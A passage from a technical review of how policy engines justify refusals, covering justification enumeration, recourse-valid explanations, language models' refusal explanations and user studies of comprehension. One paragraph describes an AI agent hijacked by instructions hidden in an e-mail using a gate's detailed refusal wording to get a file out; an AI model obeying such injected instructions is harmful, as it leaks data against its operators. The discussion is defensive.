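Policies may behave differently. About half the requests in the test policy of Arunkumar and colleagues had several minimal sufficient reasons. A policy also tends to contain separate prohibitions that lead to the same decision, so the justifications for that decision may have little in common. For example, J2 shares no statement with J1 or J3. A hitting set tree performs worst when justifications don't overlap. If a request broke 30 unrelated prohibitions, the tree would have billions of nodes, but the method for Horn rules would need only 30 searches and a modest number of checks. The total number of justifications is also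 likely to be small, since there can be at most one per blocking rule if every blocking rule refers directly to facts of the case.

### One formula for all the reasons

A program can also store all the justifications in one expression, called a *pinpointing formula*. It treats each statement as a variable that is true if the statement is present, and the formula is true exactly when the statements present entail the conclusion. For Case A, the formula is

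(r5 ∧ f3 ∧ f4) ∨ (r2 ∧ f2 ∧ ((r1 ∧ r4 ∧ f1) ∨ (r3 ∧ f6))).

Each minimal set of variables that makes the formula true is a justification. A glass-box reasoner can build the formula as it works, writing "and" when a step needs several statements together and "or" when it finds another way to reach the same result.

The formula can be far shorter than the list. If we number the nine statements about invoices s1 to s9, their eight justifications fit into

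s1 ∧ (s2 ∨ s3) ∧ s4 ∧ (s5 ∨ s6) ∧ s7 ∧ (s8 ∨ s9).

For n = 30, a formula with 90 variables replaces more than a billion justifications. A reader can see where the alternatives are without going through every combination. But this formula is unusually tidy, and Peñaloza and Sertkaya point out that extracting particular justifications from a pinpointing formula is itself a hard problem.

Database researchers use similar expressions to trace where a query's answer came from. In *semiring provenance*, multiplication combines pieces of data that the answer uses together, and addition combines alternatives. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) extends the method to ontologies, where rules as well as facts carry labels. Under some conditions, one version of this provenance can be determined from the justifications. A simpler version, called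 *lineage*, collects everything used in any derivation into a single set, including derivations with unnecessary steps. For a restricted language, a program can compute it in polynomial time. Any statement outside that set belongs to no justification, so lineage is an efficient way to rule statements out.

### Enumeration with a SAT solver

Many current tools use a SAT solver to keep track of the search. In one common scheme, the solver proposes the largest set of statements that it hasn't excluded, and a reasoner checks whether that set entails the decision. If it does, the program reduces the set to a justification and adds a condition that excludes every set containing that justification. After finding J2, for example, it requires all later proposals to omit at least one of r5, f3 and f4. If the proposed set doesn't entail the decision, the statements missing from it form a minimal repair,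 and the program requires later proposals to include at least one of them. The search ends when no set satisfies all the conditions.

The program then has complete lists of justifications and repairs, and the two lists together prove that nothing is missing. In Case A, the justifications give three conditions and the repairs give four. An auditor can check each justification and repair with a reasoner, then use a SAT solver to confirm that no set of facts satisfies all seven conditions. If the company had omitted the justification {f2, f6}, the set containing just those two facts would satisfy the remaining six conditions, and the solver would find it.

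Another approach translates the reasoner's steps into the solver's language. The step from r2 and f2 to "the recipient is external" becomes the clause ¬r2 ∨ ¬f2 ∨ external. Finding justifications then means finding minimal unsatisfiable subsets, and fast tools for this already exist. According to Chen and colleagues, this approach has produced effective systems, mainly for EL.

### Union and intersection

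When there are too many justifications to list, a company can still record which statements belong to all of them and which belong to at least one.

Finding the *intersection*, the statements that every justification contains, is easy. The program removes each statement in turn from the full set and checks whether the decision still follows. If it doesn't, every justification contains that statement. Unlike the deletion algorithm, this procedure always restores the statement before testing the next; the two are otherwise the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it took 0.46 seconds on average, compared with 0.40 seconds for finding one justification, though its median time was lower.

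The intersection can also show that a decision has only one justification. If the statements in the intersection entail the decision by themselves, they are its only justification. A company that records "this was the only reason" can therefore prove it with one check per statement and one more for the intersection.

In Case A, the intersection is empty, so the policy still blocks the request whichever one of the eleven statements we remove. Chen and colleagues found an empty intersection for only 2.35% of all entailments, and for 16% of those with several justifications. Empty intersections may be more common in policies with unrelated prohibitions.

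The *union* contains every statement that belongs to at least one justification. Computing it is harder, because it requires settling the question in the second row of the table for every statement. Unless P = NP, no method that treats the reasoner as a black box can always find the union with a polynomial number of calls. But finding the union often takes less work than listing every justification. Chen and colleagues grow a hitting set tree and abandon any branch whose remaining statements are all in the union already, since it can't add anything new. They also tried checking each statement separately with a SAT-based tool.

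The table gives times in seconds for entailments with several justifications, in ontologies that both methods could handle. The last column is for a standard software library that lists every justification first.

| | Tree with early stopping | SAT-based tool | Listing every justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.007 | 0.113 | 0.442 |
| Mean | 0.322 | 0.261 | 2.781 |
| Maximum | 970.8 | 10.3 | 1,628.9 |

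The tree was usually fastest, but the SAT-based tool never took much more than ten seconds, so it might be the better choice for a gate that has to respond within a fixed time.

### What to record

A company must decide which of these results to record. The simplest choice is to keep one justification. In Case A, that may be J2, which omits the credentials, but an auditor who checks J2 will find nothing wrong.

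If a company always tests an embarrassing rule first, such as one that blocks transfers to people of a certain nationality, each record is accurate, but together the records make the rule look much less important than it is. This choice also affects the person refused, who can respond only to the reasons they are given.

Recording the smallest justification seems more neutral, and Peñaloza and Sertkaya describe small size as a simple and effective guide to which justifications people will understand, though not the only one. But the size of a justification depends on how the policy is worded. J3 has four statements because r3 relies on r2 to define "external". If r3 mentioned unapproved domains directly, J3 would have three statements and tie with J2. A company could also add a definition or two to an embarrassing rule so that no justification containing it is ever the smallest, without changing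 any decisions.

A third option is to rank the reasons by importance and record only the highest-ranked one that applies, such as the leaked credentials in Case A. This still hides the lower-ranked reasons, but anyone who has the ranking can repeat the selection and check it. The company has to fix and publish the ranking before the cases arise, because otherwise it could choose a ranking that produces the reason it wants. It also has to store the version of the ranking it used with each decision.

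Recording every justification leaves the least room to choose which ones to report. It can still miss a reason hidden inside a long statement, a problem known as masking. A complete list can also be too long to read, as with 837 justifications of one refusal, and a company could hide an awkward reason in the middle. It helps to group justifications that share statements and to show the most important ones first.

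The union is compact, but it doesn't show which statements belong to the same justification. In Case A, it contains everything except the fact that the day is Tuesday, so a reader could easily conclude that the refusal depended on both the contractor and the password, when either was enough alone. The intersection is empty, which would correct that impression but wouldn't show what the separate reasons were.

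For a policy of ordinary size, the best choice is usually to store all the justifications and display one, chosen by a published ranking, with a note that it is, say, one of three. If the search runs out of time, the company should store the justifications it found and state that there may be others. It should add the intersection, which takes little computation, and the union if there is time. The company should also fix the time limit and search order in advance. Otherwise it could stop searching as soon as it found reasons it liked, and still truthfully describe the list as incomplete.

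## Telling a refused person what would change the decision

An auditor wants to know whether a refusal followed from the policy, but the person refused usually wants to know what to do next, and a true justification can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the company tells the sender in Case A only that an invoice contains customer data and the recipient's domain is not approved (J1). The sender spends a week getting the domain approved and tries again, but the gate still refuses because the sender is a contractor and the file is confidential (J2).

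A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of case facts that someone could change to reverse the decision. If the policy permits whatever it doesn't block, as in Case B, Case A's contrastive explanations are the four minimal repairs among its facts: {f2, f3}, {f2, f4}, {f1, f3, f6} and {f1, f4, f6}. Each includes f3 or f4, neither of which is in J1.

### Recourse validity

Arunkumar calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites, with the request unchanged, would reverse the decision. Without that condition on the request, the advice could be to ask for something else. The contractor wants to send this invoice, so f1 is fixed, and "send a different file" doesn't count.

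To find what is blocking the contractor, we start with the minimal sufficient reasons {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} and {f2, f6}. Crossing out f1 leaves {f2}, {f3, f4} and {f2, f6}. We then discard any set that contains another, which removes {f2, f6} because it contains {f2}. The *remaining reasons* are {f2} and {f3, f4}. The password (f6) drops out because deleting it would not help while the domain is unapproved (f2), and once the domain is approved, the password is no longer a reason for refusal.

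An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when the cited facts that the person may change include at least one member of every remaining reason. This is the hitting-set relation between justifications and repairs, with the request held fixed. To prove it, first suppose the explanation cites no member of some remaining reason. The person can then change every cited fact and leave that reason intact, and the reason and the fixed request together still guarantee a refusal. Conversely, suppose no change to the cited facts reverses the decision. Then the other facts guarantee the refusal by themselves, so they contain a minimal sufficient reason. Removing the facts about the request from that minimal reason leaves a set that contains a remaining reason, and the explanation cites no member of it.

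J1, J2 and J3 each fail this test when cited alone. J1 and J2 together pass, although they omit the credentials, so an explanation can be recourse-valid without being complete. A single reason is enough only if it shares a changeable fact with every other remaining reason. A company can therefore use its policy to identify refusals that need more than one reason before anyone writes an explanation.

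### Seven rule systems

Arunkumar turned seven existing sets of rules into small programs and checked every possible combination of facts. Two are example policies for Cedar, one for shared documents and one modelled on the code-hosting site GitHub. Two come from Gatekeeper, which screens requests to run software on Kubernetes clusters. The other three are US eligibility rules for food assistance (SNAP), federal student aid (Title IV) and public housing (HUD). The percentages in the table are shares of the refusals with two or more remaining reasons.

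| Rule system | Refusals | With two or more remaining reasons | No single reason gives recourse | Nothing the person can change gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, documents | 4,504 | 1,900 | 95% | 15% |
| Cedar, GitHub | 336 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, allowed repositories | 448 | 192 | 100% | 0% |
| Gatekeeper, privileged containers | 276 | 56 | 100% | 0% |
| Food assistance | 3,108 | 2,176 | 95% | 45% |
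| Student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 | 99.8% | 70% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 | 100% | 86% |

In six of the seven systems, giving a refused person one correct reason almost never helps when there are several. The GitHub policy is the exception because all its reasons involve the person's role, so changing the role invalidates them all.

The privileged-containers rules show why it matters what counts as the request. They apply only to new software, not to updates, so if a developer could turn the request into an update, every reason for refusing it would be defeated. But the developer wants to start something new, and as long as that stays fixed, defeating any single reason would not be enough to change the decision.

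These figures weight every combination of facts equally, including some that may rarely occur, so they don't measure how often real applicants face several reasons for refusal at once. But they do show that the problem is inherent in rules that make any one disqualifying condition enough for refusal, as most eligibility rules do.

### What language models tell refused people

In one case in the study, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, was given both rules. It explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the correct regulation, but didn't mention the home. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be turned down for owning a home. Neither obstacle is permanent, so the family could have learned how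 to qualify from an explanation that cited both.

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations of this kind from 20 models. Each model saw the request, the decision and the policy. In the basic version of the task, it had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Qwen3-14B, one of the 20 models, then listed the facts given as reasons in every explanation, including its own, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

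The first question was whether ordinary correctness checks would catch the bad explanations. The measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

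When a refusal had one reason, checking whether the explanation named a reason that applied gave an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller open models. When a refusal had several reasons, the same check scored 0.49 across all 20 models, and two finer measures of correctness scored 0.48. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one sufficient reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused.

Language models did only slightly better as judges when asked whether the reasons were true. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.62. When asked instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The second question therefore helps only if the judge is capable, and identifying the capable judges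 required the exact calculation. A company with an executable policy can run that calculation itself and doesn't need a judge.

How often the explanations gave recourse depended heavily on the model. On refusals with several reasons, the rate was 23% to 70% for the 11 smaller open models, 44% to 97% for four larger ones, and 92% to 99% for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It fell as the reasons multiplied:

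| Remaining reasons | Facts to change, on average | Smaller open models | The same, asked for every rule | Four open models with more reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row covers only 34 refusals. Three commercial models scored 76% on them at low reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93% and GPT-6 Luna to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only to 78%.

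The smaller models did poorly partly because they explained one reason thoroughly. All 11 would have given recourse more often if they had picked the same number of facts at random from all those that belonged to any reason. The models also tended to pick the same reason as one another. On the test gate from the earlier experiment, when two of five open models each gave a single reason, they gave the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% by chance. Asking a second model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what the first left out.

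### Asking for every reason

Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the refusal, raised recourse by between 14 and 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The explanations also became longer, from an average of 3.3 cited facts to 4.6 for the smaller models, and more of the cited facts were irrelevant.

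The prompt's description of the policy also affects how often explanations give recourse. On the test gate, Haiku gave recourse in 75% of explanations when the prompt said that the first matching rule decides, and it tended to report only that rule. The rate was 100% when the prompt said that every matching rule applies independently. A company whose gate stops at the first match should make sure its explanations still cover the other matching rules.

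A more obvious instruction, to tell the person exactly what would need to change, made almost no difference for the three models tested with it. Calculating all the reasons and putting them in the prompt worked best. The same three models then gave recourse 95% of the time on average, compared with 23–40% under the basic prompt.

Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests that change. Arunkumar therefore had a language model extract the specific changes that each explanation proposed, and ran the policy again with exactly those changes. When those three models were asked what would need to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice as written worked only 17% to 21% of the time. In a larger comparison, 13 models addressed the person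 directly, with no length limit. Their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, and for every model it worked less than four-fifths as often as recourse validity would imply.

A company can run the same test before it sends a letter by applying the proposed changes to the case and running the policy. If the answer is still a refusal, it withholds the letter. The company also has to decide how many options to offer. The contractor in Case A needs an approved domain and either a different classification for the file or a member of staff to send it. Advice that leaves out the staff option is shorter, but that option may be easier to arrange than changing the classification.

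Most of the weaknesses in the evidence are in the step that extracts facts from text. One person checked the extraction by hand on 200 explanations and reached the same verdict on recourse as the software for 95% of them. Nobody checked the extraction of proposed changes this way. The rule programs are also simplified. The one for food assistance covers only one-person households, and some of the federal regulations the programs are based on do not yet reflect newer statutes.

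No refused applicant took part either. In a simulation, six language models read plain-language refusals and chose which facts to change. When the refusal gave only one reason, they chose a set of changes that dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96%. That wide range suggests that some readers would still struggle to work out what to change from a complete list, though people may do better or worse than the models.

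### Facts that nobody can change

Under the basic definition, an explanation that cites an applicant's citizenship can count as giving recourse, since a different citizenship would reverse the decision, but it isn't useful advice. Arunkumar therefore also uses a stricter definition, which holds fixed any fact that a person can't reasonably be told to change. For student aid, these facts are citizenship and already having a bachelor's degree, which rules out a Pell Grant. For public housing, they include lifetime registration as a sex offender. A ban that follows an eviction for drugs counts as changeable, because it lapses after three years and has an exception for rehabilitation. A letter refusing someone because of such a ban should give the date it ends.

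If the fixed facts are enough to force the refusal, no explanation can give recourse. This happens in 86% of the public-housing refusals with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 45% of those for food assistance, again with every combination weighted equally. Telling the person that no change would help is still useful, because it saves them a second application. Arunkumar didn't measure whether language models' explanations include this.

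If the contractor in Case A can't change their own status or the file's classification, they can do nothing about J2 and should be told that getting the domain approved won't be enough for them to send this file. Approval might still be worth getting if a member of staff could send the file.

Many facts are neither fixed nor easy to change. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) gives each attribute in an access policy a number that represents how hard it is to change. The program arranges the policy as a tree in which each level tests one attribute. A refused request stops at a dead end, and the program searches outward from there for a permission, adding up the numbers for the changes along the way. The policies contain only rules that grant access, so the program needs to find only one rule that the person could satisfy.

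Putting the attributes that are hardest to change near the top of the tree made the search faster. On an artificial policy with 2,000 rules, the program found a route to permission for every refusal in about 2.4 milliseconds, but the route required four changes on average. On a small healthcare policy, the route required between one and two changes.

A person assigns the cost of each change, and poorly chosen costs can lead to impractical recommendations. In one example, a human resources manager with medium clearance is refused access to a document. Changing department has a cost of 50 and changing clearance has a cost of 70, so the program recommends that the manager move to the finance department. The move would reverse the decision, but few people would change jobs just to get access to a document.

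### Four reasons for refusing credit

US credit law has dealt with a version of this question for decades. Unlike general rights to an explanation of automated decisions, Regulation B spells out what a lender must tell a rejected applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

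That advice is hard to reconcile with the results above, since refusals with four or more remaining reasons needed 4.5 changes on average. As Arunkumar points out, a notice can follow the guidance and still give no recourse. But the conflict is smaller for credit scores than for eligibility rules. A score adds up many factors, so an applicant who improves one of them enough may pass without changing the rest. A notice that lists four well-chosen factors could easily include one that the applicant could improve enough to pass.

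Some lenders also have rules that automatically reject an applicant for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy. These rules behave like r1, r3 and r5. The commentary requires the lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial. If five such factors applied to one person, a letter that listed only four would repeat the mistake in Case A.

Two other comments are relevant to recourse. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may list "length of residence" in the notice without adding that the period was too short. The applicant then knows which fact mattered but not what value would be acceptable. This is much like the gap between recourse validity and advice that works as written.

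The other comment concerns lenders that calculate a score first and have a person review the applications that pass. If the score leads to a rejection, the reasons given must come from the score alone. Those reasons are accurate, because the review never took place, but an applicant who improves the score may then fail the review for a reason nobody had looked for.

The rules on reasons remain in place after recent changes. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes described in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, concerns the statement of reasons. The agency had already withdrawn a 2022 circular on notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but withdrawing a circular does not alter the regulation.

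### What complete reasons reveal

A complete set of reasons describes the policy, which is an argument against disclosing all of them. Anyone who receives J1, J2 and J3 learns that the gate detects passwords, keeps a list of approved domains and treats contractors differently from staff. The contrastive explanations are worse, because they amount to instructions for getting the file out by relabeling it and sending it through an approved domain. If an AI agent made the request, the refusal goes back to the agent, and refusals from the gate that Yu and colleagues built include the policy's exact wording. If instructions hidden in an e-mail have taken control of the agent, whoever wrote them could use that wording too.

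Kapadia and Sampemane (2004), in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, proposed a compromise. Their system, Know, has a second policy, or *meta-policy*, that specifies what it may disclose about the access policy. Know represents the access rules as a decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, and uses costs to choose which permitted feedback to give. Kapadia and Sampemane were especially concerned with permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room, where a refused user might not know why.

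Chowdary and Sural measured how much secrecy reduces the amount of useful advice. They hid a growing share of the conditions in an artificial policy with 1,000 rules, and their program discarded any suggestion that involved a hidden condition.

| Share of conditions visible | Refusals with a usable explanation |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
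| 30% or less | 0% |

A policy owner could apparently hide a fifth of the conditions without reducing coverage, although the remaining suggestions were somewhat harder to carry out. Hiding more than a fifth led to steep losses. The exact thresholds are specific to this artificial policy, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in their other data.

Discarding such suggestions is better than shortening them. Every way to reverse Case A involves f3 or f4, so if the company wants to keep its rule about contractors secret, it can't give complete advice and should say that it can't suggest a change. Telling the contractor only to get the domain approved would keep the rule secret, but the contractor would waste a week and still be refused.

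Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives partial feedback on a very large scale. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, if policies of several types deny a request, the error message mentions only one type, and users should review all the other policies that apply. In January 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the messages would also identify the particular policy responsible. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* states that the identifier appears only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy, and that it reveals none of the policy's contents. After fixing the problem, users should try again and repeat the process if something else denies the request. The contractor in Case A goes through this process too, but a housing applicant can't retry in seconds as a cloud engineer can.

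Vague refusals may create a security risk. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) mentions anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access when they try to fix a refusal. An administrator who fixes one cause of a refusal and then runs into another might well be tempted to allow all access.

Withholding reasons also protects less than it seems to if people can keep trying. They can often work out a reason from the decisions alone, even with the simple heuristic of changing one fact at a time. A company that withholds reasons therefore needs to limit or monitor repeated attempts.

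How much an explanation should reveal depends on who is asking and whether the rules are already public. Eligibility rules for housing or food assistance are published law, so a full explanation reveals little. An incomplete one wastes the applicant's time and may deprive them of months of benefits. Arunkumar concludes that these applicants should be told every reason, or at least that more than one applies. Under a security policy, the company may not know whether the request came from a confused employee or an intruder, and a detailed answer would help either one.

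Even then, the company can say there are several reasons without saying what they are. In Case A, it could tell the contractor that approving the domain would not be enough, and that the security team can see the full list and help with a legitimate transfer.

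## How well people understand justifications

The recourse studies tested explanations by computer, and no refused applicant read any of them. Almost everything researchers know about how people read justifications comes from ontology engineers, who use justifications to find mistakes.

### Help with debugging

Engineers want justifications. Horridge, Parsia and Sattler report in *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies* that some have switched ontology editors purely to get explanations, and that many users can't find the cause of an unwanted conclusion without them. But finding the right statements is a separate task from seeing why they lead to the conclusion. Horridge notes that none of several earlier user studies of debugging had formally examined how hard justifications are to understand.

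More recent debugging studies concern conclusions that fail to follow. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, in *In the Heart of the Beholder*, summarise interviews with 18 users of the ontology editor Protégé, who repaired small ontologies. Sixteen preferred suggestions of missing statements (abduction) to no help, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no help. In a separate experiment, 63 computer science students judged which statements followed from a list. Students who had seen no explanation of a similar case averaged 21.2 points out of 24, compared with 21.5 for those shown counterexamples and 20.8 for those shown abduction. The questions were probably too easy to show a difference, so it isn't clear that these explanations improve understanding, although people like them.

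### Twelve readers at Manchester

Horridge and colleagues report that "a wide range of people" could not understand about 20% of the justifications in a user study based on more than 100 entailments from published ontologies. Horridge's thesis describes what is almost certainly the same study, and its participants were less varied than that phrase suggests. They were 12 volunteers, all staff or students in the School of Computer Science at the University of Manchester. Their experience with OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, ranged from under six months to over four years, and all were confident that they could explain the meaning of any single statement to another person.

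Each participant worked through a random selection from a pool of 100 justifications, thinking aloud, and rated each on a six-point scale from "very easy" to "impossible". A researcher listened to check whether they had understood. Of the 227 ratings, 69 (30%) were "difficult" or worse, including 35 (15%) that were "impossible". All but one participant found at least one justification impossible.

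Horridge deliberately picked justifications that looked difficult, discarded trivial ones, and then added altered versions to get a range from easy to hard, so the 20% and 15% figures don't estimate how often people fail to understand justifications in ordinary use. However, the justifications rated "impossible" were all unaltered ones from real ontologies, so such cases do occur in practice.

Several participants wrongly believed they had understood a justification. Others couldn't see how the justification led to its conclusion and asked whether the explanation was correct. A refused customer might also question a sound refusal for this reason.

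The participants saw symbols such as C1 and C2 in place of real names. In a trial run, a biologist had seemed to understand a difficult justification very quickly but had guessed the reason from the names without following the logic.

### A short justification that experts misread

One of the hardest examples has only five statements. In plain English, they are:

1. No person is a movie.
2. Everything R-rated is a CatMovie.
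3. Every CatMovie is a movie.
4. Something is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
5. Only movies have violence levels.

These statements entail that there are no people. If any person, such as Anna, has a violence level, she is a movie by the fifth statement. If she has no violence level, then all her violence levels are high, because she has none that aren't. The fourth statement then makes her R-rated, so she is a CatMovie and therefore a movie. Anna is a movie in both cases, which the first statement forbids.

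The reader has to notice that the statements together imply that *everything* is a movie, which is not written in any of them. Many participants, including people with years of OWL experience and even developers of reasoners, missed this when the same pattern appeared in a larger justification. Some people who saw the movie example doubted that it was a justification.

Suppose a policy rule releases any file whose reviewers have all approved it. A file with no reviewers meets that condition, so the rule releases it too. The justification is valid and the fault is in the rule, but many readers would assume that the reasoner had made a mistake.

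A long justification can also be hard to follow because the reader has to find the intermediate conclusions and keep track of them, even when each step is simple. Another of Horridge's examples uses 15 statements to prove that the *Daily Mirror* is a newspaper. The reader must work out that Mick is a person because he has a pet, that he drives a white van, that men who drive white vans read only tabloids, and that the *Mirror*, which he reads, is therefore a tabloid. Participants had no trouble, however, with long chains such as "every A is a B, every B is a C, every C is a D", which they took in without going through each link.

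### A score for difficulty

Horridge turned these observations into a model that gives each justification a difficulty score. It adds up twelve components:

| Feature of the justification | Points |
|---|---|
| Different types of statement, including the conclusion | 100 each |
| Different logical constructors, such as "and", "or", "not", "some" and "only" | 10 each |
| A statement that anything whose Rs are all Cs is a D | 50 |
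| A term that applies to everything, though no statement says so | 50 |
| A term that applies to nothing, though no statement says so | 50 |
| A statement that only As have an R, when nothing is required to have an R | 50 |
| Nesting of "some" and "only" inside one another | 50 per level |
| Terms in the conclusion that are missing from the justification | 50 each |
| A conclusion of a different type from the statements | 50 |
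| Constructors in the conclusion that are missing from the justification | 1 each |
| Rules with a compound condition, after superfluous parts are removed | 100 each |
| Separate chains of simple statements, plus statements outside any chain | 10 each |

The movie example incurs the penalty for a term that applies to everything and the one for "only movies have violence levels".

Horridge set the weights by what he calls "rough and ready empirical twiddling". He scored the justifications from the exploratory study, compared pairs by eye, and adjusted the weights until the order looked reasonable. The model therefore needed a test on new justifications and new readers.

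### Testing the score

Horridge collected over 64,800 justifications from several public collections of ontologies. Many had the same logical shape and differed only in their names, such as "every A is a B and every B is a C" and "every F is an E and every E is a G". Keeping one of each shape left 11,600, and dropping those with fewer than four statements or more than ten left 3,199. Nearly 40% of the original justifications had no counterpart in this final set, mostly because they consisted of a single trivial statement. The test therefore excluded many justifications that anyone trained in OWL could read at a glance. It also excluded the middle of the difficulty scale, comparing only justifications that scored 200 to 800 ("easy") with those that scored 1,200 to 1,800 ("hard").

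Horridge tested whether people understood justifications by showing them a set of statements and a possible conclusion and asking whether the conclusion followed. He didn't ask them whether they understood, because people had wrongly claimed that they did. The conclusion always followed, though the participants didn't know this, and he counted "no" and "not sure" as errors.

Horridge's participants had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a justification, which is a substitute for the real task. Someone who receives a justification already knows that the conclusion is supposed to follow and has to work out how. Participants could answer "yes" without knowing why, and someone who gave up and said "no" might have found the connection if told that there was one. The error rates are a reasonable way to rank justifications by difficulty, but they don't measure how many people would understand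 a given explanation.

In a pilot, seven experienced researchers and doctoral students made three errors in 21 answers on the three easy items and 12 errors in 14 answers on the two hard ones. The main test used 14 volunteers from a master's course on ontologies, who had studied OWL for five weeks without any training on justifications.

| Item | Predicted difficulty | Score | Errors among 14 students | Mean time in seconds |
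|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM1 | Easy | 654 | 6 (43%) | 103 |
| EM2 | Easy | 703 | 6 (43%) | 163 |
| EM3 | Easy | 675 | 10 (71%) | 134 |
| HM1 | Hard | 1,380 | 12 (86%) | 247 |
| HM2 | Hard | 1,395 | 13 (93%) | 100 |
| HM3 | Hard | 1,406 | 6 (43%) | 157 |

Overall, the students gave wrong answers on 52% of the items the model rated easy and 74% of those it rated hard. Of the nine pairs of an easy and a hard item, five showed a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction. The model predicts difficulty better than guesswork, but it is just as important that people with five weeks of training got about half of the easy items wrong. Time was a poor measure of difficulty, since the item with the most errors also took the least time, presumably because students gave up on it.

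Two items did not match the difficulty predicted by their scores. EM3 was harder, and HM3 appeared to be far easier. To find out why, Horridge gave the same items to three very experienced OWL users, who described their reasoning aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

In EM3, the reader has to show that every C1 is a C7 and is related to a C10 by the relation prop1. One of the seven statements mentions prop1 in a clause about C6, which the conclusion doesn't need. All three participants first tried to find a use for that clause because it looked relevant. They eventually answered correctly, but less confident students may not have got past it. The model has no component for this sort of distraction, and adding one is difficult because some superfluous text is harmless. In J1, for example, the half of r4 about keeping invoices for seven years would mislead few readers, as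 it has no obvious connection with blocking a file. A surplus clause about external recipients would be much more likely to mislead them.

None of the three follow-up participants could explain why the conclusion of HM3 followed, though two said that it did. Its first and last statements look alike, and one participant gave this similarity as the reason. Eye tracking showed that the participants looked mostly at those two statements and little at the ones between. The students may have reached the right answer in the same way, so the test probably failed to detect that they misunderstood HM3. The follow-up can't prove this, since it involved different people.

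### Other ways to predict difficulty

Engström, Nizamani and Strannegård, in *Generating Comprehensible Explanations in Description Logic*, tried a measure based on the limits of human working memory. They counted the steps in the shortest proof that reaches the conclusion without requiring the reader to hold more than a small amount of formula in mind at once. They then simplified EM1 and compared the measure with the students' results on five of the six items.

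The measure correctly ranked EM3 as the hardest of the easy items, at 18 steps, compared with 11 for the simplified EM1 and 14 for EM2. But it gave HM2 only 13 steps, although 13 of the 14 students got it wrong. Engström and colleagues suggest that the measure omits the effort of finding the short proof. Readers of a bare justification have to make that effort themselves, because it contains the starting points and the conclusion but none of the steps.

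In 2012, Nguyen and colleagues wrote 51 single steps of reasoning in English and asked people recruited online whether each was correct. The share who said yes became that step's "facility index". Perleth, Schiller and Glimm report in *Applying a Model of Text Comprehension to Automated Verbalizations of EL Derivations* that Nguyen and colleagues then assumed they could multiply these indices to predict how many people would accept an argument with several steps. If 80% of readers accept one step and 70% accept another, about 56% should accept an argument that needs both. Tests on two-step arguments partly confirmed this, but nobody had tested longer ones. The method would suit a company whose policy reuses the same few kinds of reasoning, because it could test each kind once on its own readers.

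### Words that mislead

Some logical expressions cause trouble even in short arguments. Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2014), in *The usability of Description Logics*, gave 21 questions to 12 computing researchers at the Open University in Britain. All had at least a little knowledge of logic and of OWL. Each question listed some statements, with English keywords in place of logical symbols, and asked whether a further statement followed. At least ten of the twelve answered 16 of the questions correctly. The other five gave more trouble:

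| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Understanding "not (A and B)" | 25% |
| Seeing that a more specific relation need not be transitive when the general one is | 33% |
| Using a functional property, which gives each thing at most one value | 50% |
| Following a chain of "has some" statements | 67% |
| Combining two overlapping categories | 75% |

On the first question, a thing that is "not (an event and a quality)" could still be one or the other, but many people apparently read the phrase as "neither an event nor a quality". That reading is correct for a matching question that used "or" instead of "and", and 92% of answers to that question were correct. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people without training in logic scored 18% on similar sentences with "and" and 89% on those with "or", so training seems to have helped very little.

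This mistake matters for policies because most rules have more than one condition. Suppose a record states that r5 did not apply because the file was "not both confidential and sent by a contractor". A hurried auditor could conclude that the file wasn't confidential, when it may have been confidential but sent by an employee. Stating which condition failed is safer.

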